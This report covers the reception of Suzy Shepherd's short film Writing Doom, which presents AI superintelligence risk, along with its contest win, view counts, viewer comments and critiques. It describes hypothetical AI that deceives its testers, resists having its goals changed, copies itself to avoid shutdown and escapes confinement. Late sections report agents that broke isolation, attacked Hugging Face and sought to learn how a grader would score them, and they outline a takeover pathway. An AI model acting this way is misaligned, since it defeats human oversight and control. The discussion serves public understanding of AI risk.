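# How Suzy Shepherd's film Writing Doom was received as an introduction to AI risk

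## The film, the contest it won and the audience it reached

*Writing Doom* is a 27-minute comedy-drama about a group of television writers who have to make an artificial superintelligence the villain of their next season. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI system that outperforms the best humans across a very wide range of cognitive tasks. The film's subject comes from AI safety, the study of how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Suzy Shepherd, who wrote and directed the film, is a British editor and director who has worked mostly on short documentaries and factual projects, for clients including the University of Oxford, the World Health Organization and the BBC, according to Shortverse's *Suzy Shepherd*.

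The film appeared on YouTube in October 2024 and won the grand prize in a contest run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Two years later it had more than a million views. The written response is very small for a film with that many views, and consists mainly of contest judges' notes, viewers' comments and a few forum posts.

### The story and its argument

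The film's main characters write a political drama about the British intelligence services as new technologies disrupt world affairs. Jerry, the head writer, insists that the show is speculative fiction and for grown-ups. Gail is the technology consultant, Anders studied international relations, and Mimi joined the previous season. Max, the newcomer, is doing a PhD in machine learning. His fan fiction about the show was so popular that its readers petitioned to get him into the writers' room. The executives have ordered that the overarching villain of season six be an artificial superintelligence (ASI).

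For the villain, Gail suggests chatbots that put knowledge workers out of their jobs, and Anders suggests autonomous weapons. Max points out that neither is an artificial superintelligence (ASI). An ASI would itself be the villain, whereas the villain behind a misused tool is the person misusing it. It would also be much cleverer than any human at a whole range of tasks, while today's chess programs are cleverer at only one. Max says an ASI could come about through what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that can write code improves its own code, the improved version is better at making improvements, and the cycle repeats. One colleague thinks an ASI would be too easy to defeat, Max thinks defeating it would be impossible, and the writers spend the rest of the film trying to settle the question.

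An early objection is that a machine can't want anything. Gail replies that people say genes "want" us to survive, although genes decide nothing. They mean that genes act on the world in ways that bring about a certain result, and she proposes thinking of an ASI in the same way. This step is important because the rest of the argument requires only a system that steers towards some outcome, even if it has no feelings or spite.

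Max picks winning at chess as his example of a goal for an AI. Stockfish is a real chess program that no human can beat, and in his telling its training amounted to a single instruction to increase its probability of winning as much as possible. Stockfish is too narrow for that goal to be dangerous, but a more general system with the same goal could work out that extra computers and electricity would improve its odds, and could take them from homes and hospitals. In his scenario, the internet goes down, food supplies fail, and millions starve. When told that a chess program is unlikely to do this, Max changes the goal to curing cancer and gets the same result. The goal of happiness also ends badly. Once somebody defines it as dopamine, he arrives at a trillion caged rats on heroin.

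Sofia Pires, one of the contest's judges, recognised the film's chess example as a version of an old thought experiment, the "paperclip maximiser", in her comment on the contest's web page, the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024). In the original, an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses up all available matter and energy to make more of them. One YouTube viewer made the same connection and recommended the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in a comment that Pluimers (2025) quotes in *Writing Doom*, a blog post for the film's first anniversary. Shepherd's version keeps the logic (a harmless goal, no limit on how far to pursue it, and resources that always help) but uses a game at which most people already know that computers win.

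Gail says the machine could do harm through apathy, without being evil. Someone in charge of a green hydroelectric project has nothing against ants, but if there is an anthill in the valley the project will flood, the ants drown. She credits the comparison to Stephen Hawking.

The harder objection is that a very intelligent machine would know what its makers meant. Gail agrees but says this doesn't help, because humans know that sex evolved to be pleasant because it leads to reproduction, and they still invented condoms. The next suggestion is to instruct the system to follow human values, so Max has to explain how machine learning works. Developers rate the system's behavior during training, in effect with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, rather than writing its goals in. A system that has learned to look well behaved gets the same ratings as one that is, which is why it is difficult to achieve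 alignment, meaning an AI system that pursues the goals its makers intend.

Max illustrates the difficulty with a story about a five-year-old who inherits a multi-billion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can put the candidates on trial, but every adult knows when a child is watching, and a thief will behave well until he controls the company. The child is also more likely to pick a crook, who says that ice cream is good for your teeth, than an honest adult, who says no to ice cream for dinner every night. If the analogy holds, people who test an AI system could do worse than guess at random, because they would reward whatever pleases them.

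Jerry falls back on the idea of locking the ASI in an underground computer with no internet. Max asks him to imagine Einstein held prisoner by Neanderthals. Einstein would eventually persuade one of them to let him out, and the gap between a human and an ASI could be far wider. Gail replies that nobody would lock it up in the first place, since companies already connect their models to the internet and let them run code, and an AI has to do important things to be useful.

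To find a plot, Jerry makes the writers play a game in which Team Human and Team ASI trade moves. Team Human first asks the machine for permission to change its goals. The machine declines, and a speech about guitar music explains why. Human ears became sensitive to harmony because this helped our ancestors interpret the sounds around them, such as running water, and guitar riffs were an unintended side effect. Yet nobody would agree to lose their love of music after learning that it was an accident. An ASI whose goal had come out of training by accident would have just as little reason to give it up. It would treat us as we treat a tree that we cut down to make a guitar, without hatred, for the sake of something it valued more. The guitar example joins two claims that the film had argued separately until then, that an ASI's goal may be an accident and that it could harm us without malice.

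The film deals quickly with the remaining ways to stop the machine. Changing its code by force fails because it has copied itself onto a million hard drives. Cutting the power would mean persuading the whole world to switch off at once to fight an enemy nobody can see, and a careful machine would have hidden its intentions until it could keep the grid running. It doesn't need a survival instinct to protect itself in these ways, because it can't win at chess if it is off. When pressed on exactly how the machine would kill everyone, Max says he doesn't know, just as he can't predict Stockfish's moves but knows he will lose to it.

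The script leaves some room for doubt. Max calls the arguments "really fuzzy", mentions that some of the best counterarguments are that the field misunderstands how goals form, and says that experts disagree about dates, which "could be 2070, could be 2030". The writers can't find a story at first, because a villain that always wins leaves the heroes nothing to do. Jerry rings the producers, who tell him to drop the "super" and write a normal AI season. The writers then decide to set the season in the present, while there is still time, and make it about people trying to stop the arms race and prevent anyone from building an ASI until somebody understands how to do it safely.

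### The contest

FLI took entries for Superintelligence Imagined from 31 May to 31 August 2024. Entry was free and open to people of any age. Works could be in any medium, including video, board-mounted posters and video games, but had to be new and in English. Each entry had to help its audience answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?"

More than 180 submissions came in. Nine judges scored them against three criteria:

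- effectiveness at conveying the risks of superintelligence, which FLI called the most important;
- scientific accuracy and plausibility;
- accessibility and portability, meaning that a work could reach many people in many settings without losing its effect.

FLI had planned to give five prizes of $10,000. It added a $20,000 grand prize to honour *Writing Doom*, which brought the total to $70,000. Judges praised the film's script and its reach across audiences. The five other winners included a set of magazine covers from the future, an interview with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a graphic novel set on a voyage home from Mars.

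An unplanned extra prize is a stronger sign of enthusiasm than first place in a ranking, but it is still a judgment about communication. In its brief to entrants, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) assumed that people who build machines superior to themselves at everything "should expect to lose control by default", and the judges had to find the work that conveyed this best. Most of the nine judges came from communications, compliance, ethics or AI governance. One was FLI's own communications director, and none of the biographies on FLI's page describes a career in technical machine learning research. Their scores are therefore better evidence on the first and third criteria than on the second.

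The film also fits the brief closely. The script follows the order of FLI's question, explaining first what an ASI is and then how it might threaten people. Near the end a character concludes that once we create something generally smarter than us, "we lose control by default", which is almost FLI's own wording. FLI had told entrants that their audience might be sceptical and suggested they address counterarguments, which Jerry raises for most of the film.

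### Views, ratings and discussion

The film went up on YouTube on 24 October 2024, the date Pluimers marked a year later. FLI had scheduled the announcement of the winners for 25 October and barred entrants from publishing before then, so the upload and the announcement were probably part of one launch. Future of Life Institute's *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and “Writing Doom”* (2024), a podcast interview released on 8 November, covers humour, concise writing and getting feedback, among other things.

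Two commenters gave view counts for *Writing Doom* under Abramovitch's *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”* (2025), a September post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as efficiently as possible. The post compares AI safety video channels by what they achieve per dollar. One commenter gave 507,000 views and used that figure to make a rough cost estimate. The other wrote "400k". The first figure is more precise and looks like a reading from YouTube's counter, while the second is probably a round number from memory.

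The latest count is 1.2 million YouTube views, which Shepherd gives in *Development time for next film project*, a funding request on the grants site Manifund. The request is undated, but an automated assessment below it, dated 14 October 2026, repeats the number, so the film had reached 1.2 million views by then. Shepherd was citing her own success to funders, but anyone can check a YouTube view count.

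The film drew about half a million views in its first eleven months and nearly 700,000 more in the next thirteen months or less. It therefore gained views at least as fast in its second year as in its first, which is unusual for an online video. YouTube's recommendations may be part of the reason. In *[Repost from Linkedin] Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a viewer describes coming across the film in a YouTube feed in August 2025, ten months after its release, and thanks the recommender system. This is one person's account, and the view counts don't show how much of the film people watched.

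Ratings add very little evidence of how the film was received. ScreenSearch's *Suzy Shepherd*, a filmography that draws on the user-edited Movie Database, listed *Writing Doom* at 8.5 out of 10 in May 2026 but didn't give the number of votes. The same page lists one of Shepherd's earlier shorts at 1 out of 10, an average that a single vote can produce. The film also has a page on Letterboxd, where film fans log and review what they watch, but no rating from Letterboxd or IMDb turned up.

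Most of the surviving discussion that can be quoted comes from YouTube. Pluimers, a blogger, reproduced eleven comments that he found interesting. One singles out the five-year-old's search for a CEO, and two mention the guitar. He chose them from a comment section of unknown size and had no reason to pick dull or hostile ones.

The film was a side topic on the Effective Altruism Forum. It came up in a few of the 59 comments on Abramovitch's post, which had not included it. Shepherd's forum post *Seat at the Table*, about her next short film, also mentions *Writing Doom* and got only a handful of replies. One web search for threads on LessWrong, where much of the AI safety debate takes place, and one for threads on Reddit found none about the film, but single searches can miss things, so this is weak evidence that there were none. X was not searched for this report, so the amount of discussion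 there is unknown. General web searches found no press article about the film. The closest was a notice in FAD Magazine, an art publication, about the launch of the contest, published before there was a winner.

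## The case for the film as an introduction for general audiences

In the summary that the Future of Life Institute published with her contest entry, Shepherd says she wanted to introduce a broad audience to the main ideas of AI safety. Most people who recommend the film think she succeeded, and they tend to praise it as funny, clever and easy for anyone to follow.

To take the risk from an ASI seriously, a newcomer has to accept several strange claims, and most people object to each one. A lecturer has to guess those objections and hope the audience waits for the answers. Shepherd gives the objections to television writers, whose job is to find holes in a plot and who keep asking questions because they need a villain that somebody can beat. A viewer who thinks "just switch it off" soon hears a character suggest it, and then hears why it might not work.

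### What the judges praised

FLI published two judges' comments on each entry it featured. One of the judges for *Writing Doom* was Eddy Altmann, chief technology officer of Creative Conscience, a nonprofit that runs awards and training for socially minded creative work. The other was Sofia Pires, who spent years in communications and brand strategy and now writes about AI for the public. Altmann found "a great balance between engaging and informative" in the film. He thought the characters' different perspectives helped the audience connect, and that the high production quality would help make the film accessible to very many people.

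Pires called the script amazing and said it covered a great many issues. She liked how it explained what a superintelligence is and how current tools such as ChatGPT could develop into one. That connection is important for beginners, because chatbots are the AI that most people know, and people can easily dismiss a superintelligence unrelated to chatbots as science fiction. Pires also said the film takes people on "a journey of thought", with different characters presenting different perspectives.

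Judges can be expected to praise a winner, so their comments on *Writing Doom* are more informative when compared with what they wrote about other entries. Altmann struggled to stay engaged through an 80-minute animated guide to AI risk and wanted it to be more emotive. He told the maker of the Yoshua Bengio interview that a series of short videos would probably work much better. Pires thought the graphic novel about Mars should explain protein folding and the Turing test to readers who know little about AI. Altmann therefore notices when an informative video drags and Pires notices unexplained jargon, but neither made such a complaint in the published comments on *Writing Doom*.

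The film's length makes this more impressive. Justin Liang, a judge who heads compliance for Google's hardware division, gave another entry a lower mark for accessibility because it ran for over 34 minutes, and thought 10 to 15 would have been enough. Beatrice Erkers of the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, would have preferred it to be 7 to 12 minutes long. *Writing Doom* is only about seven minutes shorter than that video. A drama can probably hold people's attention for longer than a narrated explainer. Some judges may also have found the film long but not been quoted saying so, since FLI cut Altmann's comment in two places and didn't publish what Liang or Erkers thought of the film.

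### How it keeps newcomers watching

*[Repost from Linkedin] Artificial Super Intelligence*, written by a viewer who came across the film in a YouTube feed, recommends it to anyone interested in the topic, whatever their background, because only one character is an AI researcher and "he does not speak technical". Max, the researcher, avoids jargon because his colleagues are television writers, who would find it as hard to follow as the audience would.

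Max shares the explaining with the other writers. Gail supplies several of the film's most useful comparisons, including those to genes and ants. If Max had explained everything, the film would feel like a lecture. Because the other writers work out parts of the argument for themselves, viewers can feel that they are doing the same.

A solemn film on this subject risks laughter in the wrong places, but in a comedy the characters can make the jokes first and then continue the argument. According to the same recommendation, everyday conversations about ASI usually end with murderous humanoid robots, which makes the subject sound ridiculous and remote. One of the YouTube commenters whom Pluimers quotes similarly praises the film for having "no silly terminators" and for showing a machine that diverts resources to its own goals.

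Shepherd treated these as craft problems. In her podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), she discusses humour and concise writing for about five minutes each, getting feedback for more than eight, and alternative characters for more than nine. In its brief, FLI had also suggested that entrants research their audience, test a prototype and use the feedback.

Shepherd gives a more detailed account of her drafting in a forum post about her next film, *Seat at the Table*. Early drafts concentrated on the risks, and she struggled with the writing until she remembered that she had come to the subject because it was interesting, not only because it was important. She thinks the sense of wonder she then added made the film much better. *Writing Doom* fits the same principle, though she wasn't describing it. Its characters spend most of their time enjoying a puzzle, and the danger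 comes out of that puzzle.

Chana Messinger, who works on the video programme of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a more general reason to use a story. Commenting on the cost comparison described earlier, Abramovitch and Austin's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), she said that part of a video's value is whether people come away with a memorable overall sense of what it was about. She thought this might take a good story, which needs a certain length to tell. She was thinking of her own channel's videos, but if she is right, cutting *Writing Doom* to ten minutes could weaken the film by more than the loss of material alone, because the later arguments depend on the writers having tried and failed with the earlier ones.

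### What viewers took from it

Two of the commenters quoted by Pluimers have a technical background. One had worked on machine learning since long before the boom in large language models, and wrote that these arguments had been "driving me insane". The commenter didn't explain why, but was most likely frustrated at failing to get the arguments across, because they went on to call it amazing to see them put with comedy and wit. This endorsement is valuable because someone who already knows an argument is well placed to notice when a popular version distorts it.

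The other was an undergraduate studying machine learning, who said the film "really hits hard". The student explained that a model has billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and that we know very little about what goes on inside, so we have to use its output to judge what it has learned, and a smart model could easily fool us. This is the problem of the five-year-old choosing a chief executive in technical terms, so the analogy had conveyed the problem accurately. Two comments can't show what people in the field generally think of the film, especially since a machine learning researcher who found it silly had little reason to comment.

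Viewers who mention no technical background mostly name a line or an image that stayed with them, such as the child's search for a CEO or the guitar. One chose "people don't want to change what they want" as the best takeaway. It is a good choice because it sums up the film's explanation of why an ASI would resist having its goals changed, one of the harder ideas in the script.

The best evidence that viewers learned something is a comment in which they give their own example. The viewer who made the remark about terminators goes on to compare humans under an ASI to highland gorillas, which people have pushed into smaller and smaller areas without setting out to get rid of them. The film makes this point with ants, so the viewer either understood the idea well enough to find another example or knew it already. Another commenter wrote an extra scene in which Max writes down one plan for killing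 everyone and shows it only to Gail, who is horrified and agrees that it would work. The scene is a good answer to Jerry's demand for details, which Max never satisfies in the film.

Some viewers left with a slightly different idea from the one Shepherd was building towards. One was struck by the guitar, which was meant to illustrate indifference, and went on to worry that an ASI might farm us for its pleasure. Another, who recommended the film in August 2025, came away with a milder conclusion than the film's, that a misaligned intellect would be extremely dangerous but wouldn't necessarily cause extinction. But an introduction can succeed without producing full agreement, and both viewers had moved well beyond the idea of killer robots.

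None of the quoted commenters says they were new to the subject. Two worked on or studied machine learning, one recommended Nick Bostrom's book, and another quoted Arthur C. Clarke on creations that share none of our desires. People who care enough about superintelligence to comment on a 27-minute film about it are more likely than most to have met the arguments before. Their praise is decent evidence that the film is faithful and memorable, but much weaker evidence that someone who has never thought about ASI can follow it, which matters most for an introduction.

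### What AI safety communicators said

The two commenters who gave view counts under Abramovitch and Austin's post also said what they thought the film was good for. Michaël Trazzi, who made a documentary about a proposed Californian AI law and posts AI safety clips on TikTok, called it "quite educational". He valued its originality most, because many recent videos had amplified AI 2027, an already widely discussed written scenario of rapid AI progress, while Shepherd had found another way to explain the problem. This is reasonable, since someone whom the scenario videos didn't interest has little to gain from another one but may well watch a comedy about a writers' room.

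William Kiely's praise was more limited. He expected that the film had helped to shift the Overton window, the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming extreme, but he did not expect it to create AI safety researchers. In the same thread, Austin, the post's co-author, distinguished between videos that introduce people to a topic, persuade them to act, or inform people who already work in the field. Kiely placed *Writing Doom* in the introductory group.

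The contrast with Robert Miles, who makes technical explainers on YouTube, supports him. Abramovitch asked around fifty people about AI safety YouTubers, and reports that all of them mentioned Miles first and three said they work in the field because of his videos. Nobody in the thread says anything similar about Shepherd's film. Kiely's more hopeful claim, about the Overton window, is an expectation that he didn't support with any measurement.

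Trazzi and Kiely were also speaking up for a film that their colleagues had overlooked. Messinger's *What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?* (2025), a long list of people making AI safety videos, appeared a few days later and left the film out, as Abramovitch and Austin had. Trazzi asked Messinger to add Shepherd and she thanked him, but Shepherd was still missing after the list was updated that December, although it has a section for filmmakers. Messinger was mapping who was active in the field, so the omission isn't a verdict on the film, but it does suggest that *Writing Doom* was not the first thing to come to mind, even for people who follow AI safety video closely. The favourable view among AI safety communicators rests on a few individuals.

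### Recommendations and actual use

The clearest example of someone recommending *Writing Doom* as an introduction is *AI safety*, a page of links on the GISAXS website. The page divides its learning resources into "Light" and "Deep" and lists the film first among the light ones, above a TED talk by the technology critic Tristan Harris and a written "casual intro" to alignment. The deep ones include a textbook and a short course from Google DeepMind. Whoever made the list evidently sees the film as something to watch before moving on to harder material, which is the role Shepherd had in mind for it. But a film is easy to recommend, and a recommendation doesn't show that anyone watched it.

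Two groups went further and organised screenings. The Humanist Community in Silicon Valley scheduled one for Sunday 8 June 2025 at the public library in Los Altos, California, with a forum that people could also join on Zoom and lunch afterwards. This is a general discussion group with no special connection to AI, so the event is a good test of the film's reach. But the organisers don't seem to have formed an independent view of the film before they advertised it. The Humanist Community's *"Writing Doom", a short fiction film about the dangers of AI* describes it as a film "from The Future of Life Institute" and repeats FLI's praise almost word for word. The prize therefore helped the film find an audience.

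The other screening was a watch party in Montréal, followed by a discussion. PauseAI Montréal's *Projection de Writing Doom* (2026), a notice posted on LessWrong in February, advertised it in English and French. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI systems, so its organisers already agreed with the film's conclusion and presumably hoped it would persuade others. Both notices were published before the events, so they show that organisers considered the film suitable for an evening or lunchtime with strangers, but not how many people came or what they thought of it.

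No school or university course or syllabus that uses the film turned up. Another contest winner, the Mars graphic novel, came with a discussion guide for high school and college classes. FLI's page lists nothing similar for *Writing Doom*, so a teacher who wanted to use it would have to prepare the questions.

People have probably also shown the film to friends and family, though the only evidence is indirect. In her post about *Seat at the Table*, Shepherd asks readers to show the new film to people who they wish understood AI better, and to report back if they can. She says it is always hard to tell what effect a film is having, especially on viewers who know little about AI, and that she found the anecdotal reports about *Writing Doom* "extremely helpful". She doesn't say how many reports she received or whether they were positive, and negative ones could have been just as helpful.

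## Objections to the film's arguments, tone and length

Written criticism of *Writing Doom* is hard to find. Web searches found no critical reviews on Letterboxd, which search engines cover only in part, and no threads on LessWrong or Reddit. Of the eleven YouTube comments that Pluimers copied, two point out a weakness in a scene, and neither is hostile. The other objections come from Pluimers himself, from contest judges writing about other entries, and from Shepherd. Nobody who rejects the whole idea of ASI risk seems to have written about the film at any length, so its arguments have not been seriously tested.

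### How the machine would do it

Late in the film, Jerry demands to know how an ASI would kill everyone, and Max says he doesn't know. One of the writers had complained earlier that you can't keep playing the "smartass" card. Many viewers will sympathise, since it isn't much of an argument to say that a villain can do anything because it is clever.

In the commenter's rewrite of this scene, Max shows a plan to Gail alone and tells her never to reveal it. Jerry accepts these terms, but when Gail says the plan can't be stopped, he asks to see it, and they refuse. Max then points out that this was only a human's plan and that a superintelligence could come up with a much better one, and he challenges Jerry to stop the plan without knowing what it is.

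Keeping Max's plan secret is the clever part of the commenter's new scene. If Max described the plan aloud, Jerry would think of a countermeasure to it, and they would end up arguing about viruses or power stations. With the plan hidden, Jerry, like a real defender, doesn't know what is coming. But the scene gives the audience no evidence. Gail, a technology consultant, is horrified because the commenter wrote her that way. A sceptic who didn't believe Max has little reason to believe a note that only Gail has read.

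In the film, Max uses chess to defend not knowing exactly what an ASI would do. He can't say which moves Stockfish will make, only that he will lose. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a danger isn't real until somebody can describe it in detail. But his confidence depends on features of chess that the world may lack. Stockfish has a long record of beating humans, while an ASI has none. Both sides in chess also start with the same pieces. An ordinary club player will beat Stockfish if it starts with few enough pieces, and a new ASI would start without hands, factories or an army. In some games, skill hardly matters beyond a certain point. No intelligence can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because correct play always leads to a draw.

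Max is right that he doesn't need to name the winning moves, but he assumes that some exist. The commenter's secret plan is meant to supply this premise, since if a human can think of a plan that works, winning moves exist. The two answers are stronger together, although the premise still depends on trusting Gail.

Max also explains more of how the machine could win than he admits. Before the game starts, he describes how it could take control by acting helpful while it works its way into governments, businesses and infrastructure, and then turning on us. He can't say how it would kill us, but the chess comparison is much more convincing by that stage, because the machine would already have most of the power.

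A similar exchange followed a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. A commenter asked how a takeover would happen, listed options including nanotechnology, a robot coup and biological weapons, and doubted that most of them would be available within six months.

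Cotra expanded her post in response to questions, and her explanation doesn't begin with any of those. In her account, agents would keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, recruit newer models, and gain control of the company as people handed more work to them. Governments and militaries might by then depend on the same systems, which could let the agents seize hard power. This is Max's story about infrastructure in more detail, and it is more useful than the chess comparison because people can dispute each step or try to block it. The last step is still vague, and one reader had to guess that "hard power" meant nuclear weapons.

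### Ideas the characters drop too quickly

The viewer who was struck by the guitar couldn't understand why the characters so easily dismiss the idea that destroying us might be "music" to an ASI. The characters leave the idea quickly, but they don't reject it. Max finishes his speech, sums up the ASI's answer as "No, thanks", and the game moves on to changing its code by force. By then Max has explained why the ASI would refuse to change its goal, which was the purpose of the speech.

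But the viewer had noticed a real ambiguity. Someone who cuts down a tree to make a guitar wants the guitar, and the tree is only material. If destroying us were itself the machine's goal, it would want something done to people in particular, and extinction might not be the worst outcome. The viewer feared that an ASI could farm us for its pleasure, which would be an example of what researchers call "s-risks", outcomes with suffering on an enormous scale.

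One reply is that very few possible goals mention humans, so an ASI with an accidental goal would probably take our resources and have no reason to keep us. This is persuasive if training produces goals more or less at random, but less so for the kind of training Max describes, in which people give the system a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, because that could produce a system that wants something involving people. The script has a joke along these lines, in which a machine that maximises happiness fills its cages with rats, so the writers try specifying human happiness and the machine cages humans instead.

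The film's treatment of how goals form is a more serious case of haste, though none of the quoted viewers mentions it. Max says some of the best counterarguments are that researchers misunderstand what goals are or how they form. Jerry asks how they form in current AI, Max admits that we have basically no idea, and Jerry asks him what his PhD was in again. If those counterarguments are right, they undermine most of the film's examples, which assume a system that pursues one outcome as hard as it can. The film spends less time on this problem than on its running joke about the animated film *Antz*. Shepherd develops only the point that not knowing how goals form is a reason to doubt that anyone can choose them safely.

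### Whether the argument needs a definition of intelligence

In his notes on the film, Pluimers says there is no good single definition of intelligence, let alone of ASI. The film's own attempt is weak, because one of the writers says intelligence is just information processing power and gives no basis for this when a colleague asks for one.

The argument doesn't depend on explaining what intelligence is. Max describes a superintelligence by what it can do, as does the Future of Life Institute's definition. Anyone can test those abilities by setting tasks and comparing results, just as a chess rating predicts who will win without explaining what chess talent is. Max's scenarios don't even require a machine that is better than people at everything. A machine that was far better at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers would be dangerous even if it was bad at other tasks, such as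 writing poetry.

The loose idea of intelligence does cause trouble in the comparisons with ants and Neanderthals. They rank all minds on a single scale, with an ASI far above us, and encourage viewers to assume that a machine far ahead of us in some ways is far ahead in all of them. Progress in AI has been less even than that. Taking over the world is an extremely open-ended task, and *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), a November essay on how society should respond to AI, describes a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones.

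The institute's definition also sets no clear threshold for a "very wide range" of tasks, which supports another of Pluimers's points, that humanity might not recognise an ASI when it first appears. His conclusion is still close to that of the film's writers. He suggests, in a line borrowed from the film *WarGames*, that the only winning move may be not to play, though he doubts that anyone will build an ASI in his lifetime.

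### Gloom, and what Shepherd did next

Shepherd herself is the harshest critic of the film's tone. In her 2026 forum post about *Seat at the Table*, she says AI stories, including her own, tend to be "doomy to the point of demotivating".

*Writing Doom* has moments that fit this description. When the writers have run out of ideas, one of them says that Western stories train us to think every fight is winnable, but in reality people sometimes just lose. Max later offers "Maybe it won't happen" as a sort of comfort, and one YouTube commenter called it the most terrifying statement of all.

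The film is also a comedy, and it ends with the writers planning a season about prevention. However, this comes in the last scene and remains a list of ideas, so viewers never see anyone try to prevent anything. Contest judge Beatrice Erkers loved that another entry, a short story about scientists who accidentally create a rapidly improving AI, was "not all doomy" and had some hope at the end.

In *Seat at the Table*, Eva visits her father's AI company and meets its flagship system, Liam, whom she imagines as a polite, precocious child. When the company's co-founder claims that Liam 7 is too dangerous to release, Eva starts to wonder whether her father can control what he has created. Shepherd made the film to quickly explain to viewers with little knowledge of AI what the technology is and how far it has come. Max's analogy casts humans as the child and the machine as the adult. Portraying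 the machine as the child instead could make it easier to care about and perhaps easier to underestimate.

The sense of wonder that Shepherd added to *Seat at the Table* can keep an audience interested, but it doesn't give them a reason to think they can help. She hopes to deal with that in her next project, where she plans to try "making prevention sexy" because the usual remedy for gloom, showing people how good the future could be, does almost nothing for her, she says. She didn't want to say much about the story yet, and said she might change her plan if *Seat at the Table* flopped.

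Her plan makes sense as drama, because people trying to prevent a disaster have a job to do and a real chance of failing. Jerry's writers lacked both for most of *Writing Doom*. But a film about exciting heroes might still make viewers feel that they can leave the problem to heroes.

The few replies to her post were friendly. One reader thanked her for making the topic more accessible and liked the choice to make the models children. Another thought people with little knowledge of AI would be able to follow the film, said the plan to make prevention motivating was important and underexplored, and offered to give feedback on scripts or write music for the score. Neither defended *Writing Doom* or said it had discouraged them. The claim that it demotivates people therefore rests on Shepherd's own judgment, which may be harsher than her audience's.

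### Is 27 minutes too long?

None of the judges' published comments call *Writing Doom* too long, but some of their complaints about other entries could apply to it. Justin Liang marked down a film of more than 34 minutes, which he thought could lose over half its length without necessarily losing its most substantive content. Eddy Altmann found the 80-minute guide too long "for the style of animation and voice over work". Both judged a video's length against what it offered. Erkers was pleased that one explainer lasted only nine minutes, but she still found it hard to imagine anyone watching all of it and wished it had some colour.

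*Writing Doom* does well by Liang's standard because it has little padding. One commenter thought it touched on just about every major aspect of dealing with an ASI. If anything, the script goes too fast, as in the parts about the music and the counterarguments about goals, and a ten-minute version would have to go even faster.

The length probably still puts some people off. Twenty-seven minutes is about right for a television episode or an evening screening, but long for someone with no interest in AI who has just received a link from a friend. *[Repost from Linkedin] Artificial Super Intelligence* describes finding the film by chance and watching to the credits, but people who give up after five minutes rarely write recommendations. YouTube's data on viewing time would settle the question, but it doesn't seem to be public. Altmann suggested breaking two of the longer entries into series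 of short videos, and part of *Writing Doom* could work that way too. The five-year-old's search for a CEO, for example, would make a good clip.

### Losing control by default

Two publications from 2026 help to test the film's central claim, that we lose control by default once we create something generally smarter than us, though neither is about the film. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the Hugging Face attack for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade them. This resembles the first half of Max's chess story, in which a system with a dull goal and no malice takes things that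 nobody offered it. It doesn't show that humans would lose to an ASI, because these agents weren't one, and many were looking for ways to cheat because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", whereas Max's machine deceives everyone until it is too late to stop it. The essay by Kapoor and colleagues is relevant to the second half of the story, in which the machine's intelligence gives it control. They expect human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society, and criticise the view that a superintelligence would sweep such limits aside. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials take years. This is a reason to doubt that a very capable system would quickly get its way, but the essay doesn't test its position against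 a hostile ASI. Rules that slow down a drug company might do little to slow down a machine that ignores them, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

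## Whether watching the film changes minds or leads to action

In the comments on *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, William Kiely said his intuition was that a short film like *Writing Doom* changes more minds per minute than the average video from an AI safety channel. He also gave a rough estimate of how much viewing time the film had produced per dollar. His intuition is much harder to check than the arithmetic behind that estimate, and people who make AI safety videos disagree about what to measure.

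### Viewing time per dollar

Abramovitch and Austin wanted to do for AI safety what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health, so they needed a common unit for comparing projects. They chose the quality-adjusted viewer-minute. A viewer-minute is one person watching one minute of a video, and the adjustment depends on who is watching, how well the message comes across and how far the evaluator agrees with it. The full calculation is:

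views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm ÷ cost

Qa weights the audience. A person picked at random from the world's population scores 1, and people with more influence, money or talent score higher. Abramovitch gave 12 to Robert Miles's viewers and 4 to those of Rational Animations, an animated explainer channel. Qf, for fidelity, compares a video with an average one by Miles. A video scores a quarter if you would swap four minutes of it for one minute of his. Qm measures agreement with the video's message, from −1 to 1. An evaluator who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety, and likes the message "pause AI" half as much, would give 0.5 to a video about pausing.

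Kiely left out the three weights. He multiplied 507,000 views by 27 minutes, assumed the average viewer watched a third of the film, and got 4,563,000 viewer-minutes. If the film cost $20,000, that is about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar.

Abramovitch used the one-third figure for creators who hadn't sent him real data. Trazzi objected that viewers watch on average only 12% of his most popular podcasts, although a good 12-minute video of his gets about 40%. A better guide is probably AI in Context, the YouTube channel run by 80,000 Hours, whose first two big videos tell a story and run for more than half an hour. The average viewer watched 29% of one and 35% of the other, so a third is a reasonable guess for *Writing Doom* and 12% is pessimistic.

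The $20,000 cost is a weaker assumption, because that is the prize Shepherd won, not what she spent. Kiely said he didn't know whether it had covered her costs and her time. Trazzi thought she had spent less than $20,000 in cash, and later suggested it might have been under $10,000. But Abramovitch also counts unpaid work at the creator's normal rate, since otherwise people could look efficient for a while by not paying themselves. Including an experienced director's time for writing, shooting and editing a 27-minute drama could easily double the total.

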